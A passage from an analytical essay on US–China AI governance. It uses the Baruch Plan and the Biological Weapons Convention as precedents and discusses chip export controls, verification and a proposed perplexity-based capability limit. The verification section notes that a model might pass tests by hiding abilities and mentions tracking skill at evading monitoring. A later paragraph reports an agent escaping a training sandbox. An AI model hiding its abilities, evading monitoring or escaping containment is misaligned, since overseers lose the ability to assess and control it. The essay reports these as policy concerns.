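Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
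| First step | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Dispose of them once control is working | Destroy them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | International ownership or management | National ownership |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws; the Security Council keeps its veto |

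Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and uranium deposits. The American plan required the Soviet Union to disclose both at the start, after which the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

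The order of steps the Soviets proposed was just as lopsided. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had large armies. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Vannevar Bush, a senior government scientist, feared that giving up the nuclear monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Both sides could have wanted the same final arrangement and still refused to sign, because the order of the steps decided who was exposed to cheating (C in the signing condition) along the way.

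Moscow softened its position on inspection that autumn. Stalin's papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But in practice, Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared sites. Wu notes that the commission's majority thought the Soviets had virtually ignored secret sites.

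The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's ideas on December 30, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as the only major point of difference. That was too hopeful, since the two sides still disagreed about ownership and the order of steps. The veto probably mattered less than either side claimed, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would have been war, which a Security Council veto couldn't prevent. The Soviet Union could still block the plan itself in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

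### World order, distrust and the American head start

Some historians attribute the Baruch Plan's failure partly to opposed visions of world order. Wu describes the two powers' ideologies as "intrinsically at odds" and quotes a historian who found the deadlock ominous because Moscow had made its objections part of its ideological conflict with the West. Baruch wanted an authority above governments, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep full freedom of action and saw the UN as dominated by America and its allies. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, thought any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American.

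But the two governments disagreed about who should rule, and hardly at all about what atomic energy was for. Both said they wanted peaceful uses and no bombs, and both privately wanted the bomb. Baruch called it a "winning weapon" in the same speech that offered to give it up. Many American officials believed it gave them power over other governments, and Stalin meant to deny them that advantage. The two governments had trouble agreeing partly because they both valued the bomb, and two governments that both expect superintelligence to settle everything would have trouble for the same reason.

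Historians attribute the Baruch Plan's failure at least as much to distrust. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies early in 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied both sides, because Soviet leaders would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their country's survival. This fear had a practical basis, since inspectors who found Soviet atomic plants would also have found targets for American bombers. The same fear later kept inspections out of the test ban treaty.

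America's head start made these problems worse. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and understood that Truman wouldn't either. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to trade away their lead.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so it is impossible to say how much each one contributed. Their list of what might have changed the outcome includes a Soviet Union content with junior status, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, equal military power, much greater fear of an arms race, and an American attack on the Soviet programme. The list doesn't include a shared ideology, although they say elsewhere that incompatible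 economic and political systems made the relationship more hostile.

### Lessons for AI

Advocates of strict AI limits can take some encouragement from this history. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacular and international politics is in crisis. But by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and both it and the Soviet government were negotiating largely for propaganda. A government may likewise propose an AI treaty mainly to be seen proposing it.

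Secrecy also made it harder to correct a bad forecast of when the American monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had said three or four, and it took four. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could challenge it. If Truman had expected the monopoly to end in 1949, he would have had more reason to bargain with it in 1946. American officials who overestimate their lead over China in AI could make the same mistake.

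The situation today differs from 1946 in ways that could make agreement both easier and harder. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons, which should make a balanced first step easier to design. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and nobody can see a similar point for AI. A country that is behind in AI may therefore never feel safe enough to stop.

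### A ban on germ weapons

A quarter of a century later, while the Cold War continued, the superpowers agreed to give up an entire class of weapons. President Richard Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. They are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the army that uses them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute.

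Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies found more useful. The Soviet Union opposed this until March 1971. Negotiators then agreed on a treaty in only a few months, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. It took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 members.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but they may keep them for vaccines and other peaceful or protective work. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto, which Baruch had warned against.

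The United States could accept these terms because it had already abandoned its biological weapons, so the benefit forgone (B) was close to zero, and because its nuclear arsenal limited the harm that Soviet cheating could do. Both governments signed even though their ideologies were as far apart as they had been in 1946.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Together with military laboratories, it developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. The Soviet government had been the first to call for the eradication of smallpox, but Ken Alibek, a deputy director who left for the United States in 1992, said that the programme also produced the virus in bulk as a weapon.

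On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked about the outbreak in 1980 but could not compel an inspection, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the deaths and that the Soviet Union had continued its weapons programme after joining the convention. He had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region when the deaths occurred. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

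Distrust may have encouraged the violation. Alibek said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show them that it had stopped.

### The attempt to add verification

After the Cold War, members of the convention tried to add a way to verify compliance. A group of experts studied possible measures from 1992, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites, receive visits and submit to investigations when other members suspected them of violations.

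The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the country's biological defences and its drug companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some force, because a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory and a cheat can remove the evidence before the visitors arrive. Supporters of the protocol replied that imperfect checks would still make cheating riskier. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

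As far as anyone knows, the reluctant party in this case was protecting only legitimate secrets, not hiding a weapons programme. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, so a government hostile to global governance can still be interested in verifying compliance.

### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

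The signing condition covers only whether a state signs. A second rough condition describes when it later cheats:

(value of cheating) > (chance of discovery) × (penalty if discovered)

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a secret programme is worth 10 to a state and discovery would bring a penalty of 40. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is 4 and the state cheats. If inspections raise the chance to 50%, the expected penalty is 20 and the state complies. But those inspections also expose the state's other secrets. If it expects a safety gain of 12 from the agreement and values those secrets at 15, it will not sign.

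Baruch insisted on close international control of atomic energy and certain punishment for violators, and countries never agreed to his plan. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was adopted without either provision, but the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, violated it almost at once. A long list of signatures on an AI treaty would therefore be little evidence that the signatories were complying.

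### What an unverified ban was worth

Defenders of the convention reply that even a ban without verification did some good. The Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons, so it couldn't openly threaten anyone with them. When Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme, Britain and the United States could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its promise, and Yeltsin could later recommit Russia to it. No government today openly claims to have biological weapons, though several openly claim to have nuclear ones.

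It is hard to know how much of this restraint the convention produced. Most armies had little use for biological weapons, and a 1925 agreement between governments had already banned their use in war. Critics also argue that an unverified ban disarms only the countries that obey it. The convention didn't disarm the United States, which had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, but such a ban could harm a country that gave up something valuable because it trusted a rival to comply.

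The norm against biological weapons probably had some value, and the world could tolerate its failure because a secret germ arsenal did not overturn the balance of power. An unverified AI ban would also be tolerable if breaking it gave the cheat no lasting advantage. The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima about nuclear weapons meets that condition. But secretly breaching a training limit might give a lasting advantage, at least in the eyes of a government that thinks the first to reach superintelligence wins.

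## Chip export controls, distrust and verification

A government can agree with a rival about what AI is for and still fear that the rival will cheat to gain a lasting lead. Many international relations scholars think that competition for advantage can block agreements by itself. If they are right about AI, the different visions in Washington and Beijing matter less than they seem to. The American limits on the chips that China can buy are a good case for testing this.

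### When a rival gains more

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, criticised scholars who expected governments to cooperate whenever both came out ahead. Realists, the school Grieco defended, think that states with no world government above them are reluctant to cooperate "even when they share common interests", as Grieco put it. A partner that gains more from a deal today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. States therefore care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as what they gain in themselves. Grieco expressed this as

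U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference between the two. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that difference.

In the hypothetical negotiation, the incident channel left the superintelligence-seeking state better off by 4 and the productivity-minded state by 1. If k is 0.5 for the productivity-minded state, it values the channel at 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5, and refuses a deal that would make it safer. A payment of 1.5 from the other state would leave each with a gain of 2.5, and both would sign. Concern about relative gains can therefore change the terms of a deal without preventing it.

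Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less when more states are involved. A country that rejects a useful deal because one partner would gain slightly more falls behind all the others that accept such deals. Snidal also found that relative gains impede cooperation much less when the states do not already face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep it than if both break it.

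This criticism is more reassuring about cooperation in the UN than between the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and so are close to Snidal's two-state case. Neither government gains much by staying silent while the other reports incidents, so the incident channel is not a prisoner's dilemma. A training limit probably is one for two governments in a race, because each would like the other to stop while it continues.

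Two governments with the same vision may find it hardest to agree on such a limit. A government that wants chips for its factories can trade with one that wants to build the most capable model, but two that want to be first have much less to exchange. Suppose being first is worth 100, and each thinks it has a 60% chance of getting there first. Each expects 60 from racing, so a deal would have to give them 120 in total, but there is only 100 to share. If each also expects to suffer 15 units of harm from accidents caused by the race, racing is worth only 45 to each, and an equal split of 50 is better for both.

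A shared hazard can therefore save an agreement between rivals with the same vision, provided that they can divide what they are competing for. They could share the income from a powerful AI system, but they can't both be first, so a government that cares only about coming first has no reason to accept half the income.

### Four years of controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was explicitly expressing a concern for relative gains. The United States introduced its first broad export controls on AI chips three weeks later.

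| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China |
| October 2023 | US | Tighter limits, after Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just below the first ones |
| December 2024 | US | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need |
| December 2024 | China | A ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
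| April 2025 | China | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them |
| April 2025 | US | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China; Washington allowed sales again in July |
| October 2025 | China | Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign goods containing Chinese ones; suspended within weeks |
| December 2025 | US | Permission to sell Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers |
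| November 2026 | US | Controls on access through data centres in other countries |

The United States often tightened its rules because companies had found a way round them. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule of November 16, 2026 requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their users. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

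The Commerce Department justified the 2022 controls mainly by the chips' military uses. In its 2026 rule, the department says it wants to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to "train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This wording is consistent with a government that thinks it is in a race to superintelligence.

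American policy, however, has been too inconsistent to fit the belief that chips decide who reaches superintelligence first and that whoever does wins everything. Trump allowed H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue, which a government convinced of this would be unlikely to do. American officials had argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That argument also concerns relative gains, but in market share more than superintelligence.

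China's strongest counter-measure is its control of rare earths, a group of metals with uses such as the magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It introduced export licences in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. In October it went further, announcing case-by-case reviews of exports meant for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended the October measures after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce later that month. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the truce now runs until January 10, 2027.

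Beijing has also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and it later limited imports of the H200. The controls and China's response reinforce each other. New American restrictions make foreign supply look less reliable, which encourages China to use its own chips and so makes later restrictions less effective.

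### How controls affect offers of safety cooperation

Each government describes its own controls as a security measure and the other's as aggression. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2025 that China had pointed "a bazooka" at the supply chains of the free world. China's commerce ministry replied that its export licensing was lawful and not a ban. American officials defend chip controls in much the same way, while Beijing calls them an abuse of national security. Either government could see the other this way without holding a particular vision of AI. China restricted rare earth exports in response to tariffs, which had nothing to do with AI.

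These suspicions extend to safety proposals that look harmless. In the week that Bessent offered to exchange best practices for testing models, he complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Washington wanted the tests in order to make AI safer or to find out how well its export controls were working. An American proposal to cap the computing power used in training would arouse more suspicion, because Washington already tries to impose such a cap on China alone.

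Chinese officials have treated location reporting, a possible verification tool, as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that the H20 had backdoors. Location reports would help American officials catch smugglers, but they could also help both governments verify compliance with a limit on AI training. If the US develops the technology purely to enforce its export controls, China will be less willing to accept it as part of an agreement.

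Diplomacy with China can also affect export controls. Trump suggested in November 2026 that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, Associated Press reported. The remark gives some evidence to American sceptics who fear that talks with Beijing will delay export controls, though Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives and the concern was the whole relationship, not AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026), the cabinet was divided over how to deal with American chips reaching China.

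Still, the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump spoke of minimum guardrails, went ahead despite the new rule, and Beijing had agreed to the incident channel after four years of chip controls. Controls evidently do not prevent cooperation that demands little, though they may do more damage to cooperation that demands more. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI and chip controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the détente.

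### The argument that controls create leverage

Supporters of chip controls can argue that they make a safety agreement more likely. Washington could offer China access to chips in return for a limit on AI. Controls also keep the largest collections of chips in fewer places, so inspectors have fewer sites to check, and a country that is well ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead.

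China's rare-earth controls show that leverage of this kind can work. Within three weeks of announcing the October 2025 measures, Beijing had a truce in which Washington suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But Beijing could offer to suspend its own measures in return. Countries could similarly escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

American chip controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so no safety measure that a Chinese laboratory could take would end them. The United Arab Emirates got American chips by accepting conditions, which shows that Washington can trade access for commitments when it wants to. A similar deal with China would be harder because the stated aim of the controls is to hinder Chinese AI training. Selling China the chips in exchange for a promise would defeat that aim unless American officials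 could verify that China was keeping the promise.

The leverage also shrinks as Chinese chips improve, and limits on H200 imports suggest that Beijing already values American chips less than Washington supposed. Congress may reduce the leverage further by making it harder for a president to trade the controls away. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

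The argument is therefore right that export controls could be used to bargain for safety measures, but there is little sign that Washington has used them that way. A fair test would be for Washington to publicly offer to relax a specific restriction in return for a specific safety measure that American officials could verify.

### What each side could check

In 2025 Mauricio Baker revisited the comparison between AI and nuclear verification with several colleagues. They found that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, using security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been thoroughly tested, and existing methods mostly allowed only partial checks.

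**Chip counts** can show how much computing power a country might have. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records are a reasonable start, but the Megaspeed case shows how quickly they become unreliable. Singapore investigated possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have been moved elsewhere, and Malaysia opened its own investigation. Both governments were on good terms with the United States, yet US officials still could not be sure where the chips were. American records also leave out the chips that China makes itself.

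Inspecting data centres would improve the count. A large site needs so much electricity and cooling that it is difficult to hide, and inspectors can count the machines inside. But they can't see what the machines are computing, and a cluster training a forbidden model may look exactly like one answering customers' questions. Devices that could tell the two apart without exposing the model are mostly still at the research stage.

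**Reports of large training runs** would reveal more about how companies use their chips. The EU already requires them for models above a threshold, and the Biden administration did until Trump revoked its order in January 2025. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can track large-scale pretraining by the computing power and energy it uses. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. These reports now reveal less, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the computing power used in training when EU officials drafted the AI Act, but developers now get much of their improvement in other ways, such as training a model to reason after pretraining or having it learn from another model's answers.

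**Shared tests** measure directly what a model can do, and the two governments could begin comparing methods now. Failing a test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a model could pass because it hid an ability or because the company submitted a weaker version, so passing proves much less.

Negotiators could start with declared chip numbers, visits to a few large sites and reports of big training runs. These measures would make it riskier to run a large secret programme, but they could not assure either government that the other had no dangerous model.

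### A limit on capability, and how to get round it

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead of the chips. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives each next token (a word or part of one) a probability, p. Then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

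A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. At 20%, the perplexity is 5, so lower is better. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

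Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but found three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), sets them out:

- It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
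- It is easy to game. A company can change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend.

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the same weakness shows up in GPT-4o, which had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

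*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z, and so gives it a probability of zero, would have infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z, because −ln(0) is infinite. It could still do almost everything a normal model can. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data and try to draw out the model's hidden abilities. Rival American companies might let a trusted third party do this. Washington seems much less likely to let Chinese auditors read Anthropic's training code, or Beijing to let American auditors into DeepSeek.

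Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the progress that companies make in their methods but can't use while a limit is in force. As overhang grows, cheating becomes more tempting. If a year of unused discoveries raised the value of a secret programme from 10 to 25, the expected penalty of 20 in the earlier example would no longer deter the state. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, particularly if companies also limited work on new methods.

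A staff member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone because so much progress now comes from using chips more efficiently (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Negotiators can count chips without seeing anyone's model, but the count becomes a worse guide each year to what the model can do. Perplexity is a better guide, though they can't trust it without access to the model. Kaplan would also track overall ability after training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would measure the danger more directly but require even more access.

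The exchange is also some evidence against the claim that rivals with the same vision are the worst placed to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect superintelligence and compete for the same customers, yet each released figures that help the other. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgency outweighed this. However, both companies are subject to a government that could turn a shared standard into law, while states, as Grieco pointed out, have no authority above them to do that. Altman and Brockman say that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it), came "at a real competitive cost".

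### Observations that would separate vision from rivalry

The history of chip controls fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right. A government may deny its rival chips because it expects superintelligence to decide everything, or because it wants to stay ahead in any important technology. The two explanations make different predictions in a few situations.

| What could happen | If vision is the obstacle | If rivalry or distrust is the obstacle |
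|---|---|---|
| Someone proposes a limit that slows both countries but preserves the American lead | Washington refuses, because it still loses the prize | Washington is interested |
| Verification becomes much better | Washington still refuses a training limit | Both governments become more willing |
| The gap between American and Chinese models changes | Willingness stays much the same | Willingness changes with the gap |
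| A new president sees AI as an ordinary tool but distrusts China as much as before | Washington becomes more willing | Washington refuses as before |
| Chinese buyers offer proof that they will use American chips only to run models, not to train them | Washington could sell the chips | Washington still withholds them |

The limit that preserves the US lead would be the most informative test, because it removes most of the rival's relative gain (R) but leaves the benefit forgone (B) in place. China would probably reject it for fear of falling behind permanently, but the US response would still be informative. The change of president would be harder to interpret, because new presidents change many policies at once.

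The evidence is missing partly because neither government has made the other these offers. The trade truce may provide a smaller, unplanned test. If it lapses on January 10, 2027, relations could worsen quickly while both governments' statements about AI stay the same. If officials then stopped answering calls about AI incidents, a difference of vision would be a poor explanation.
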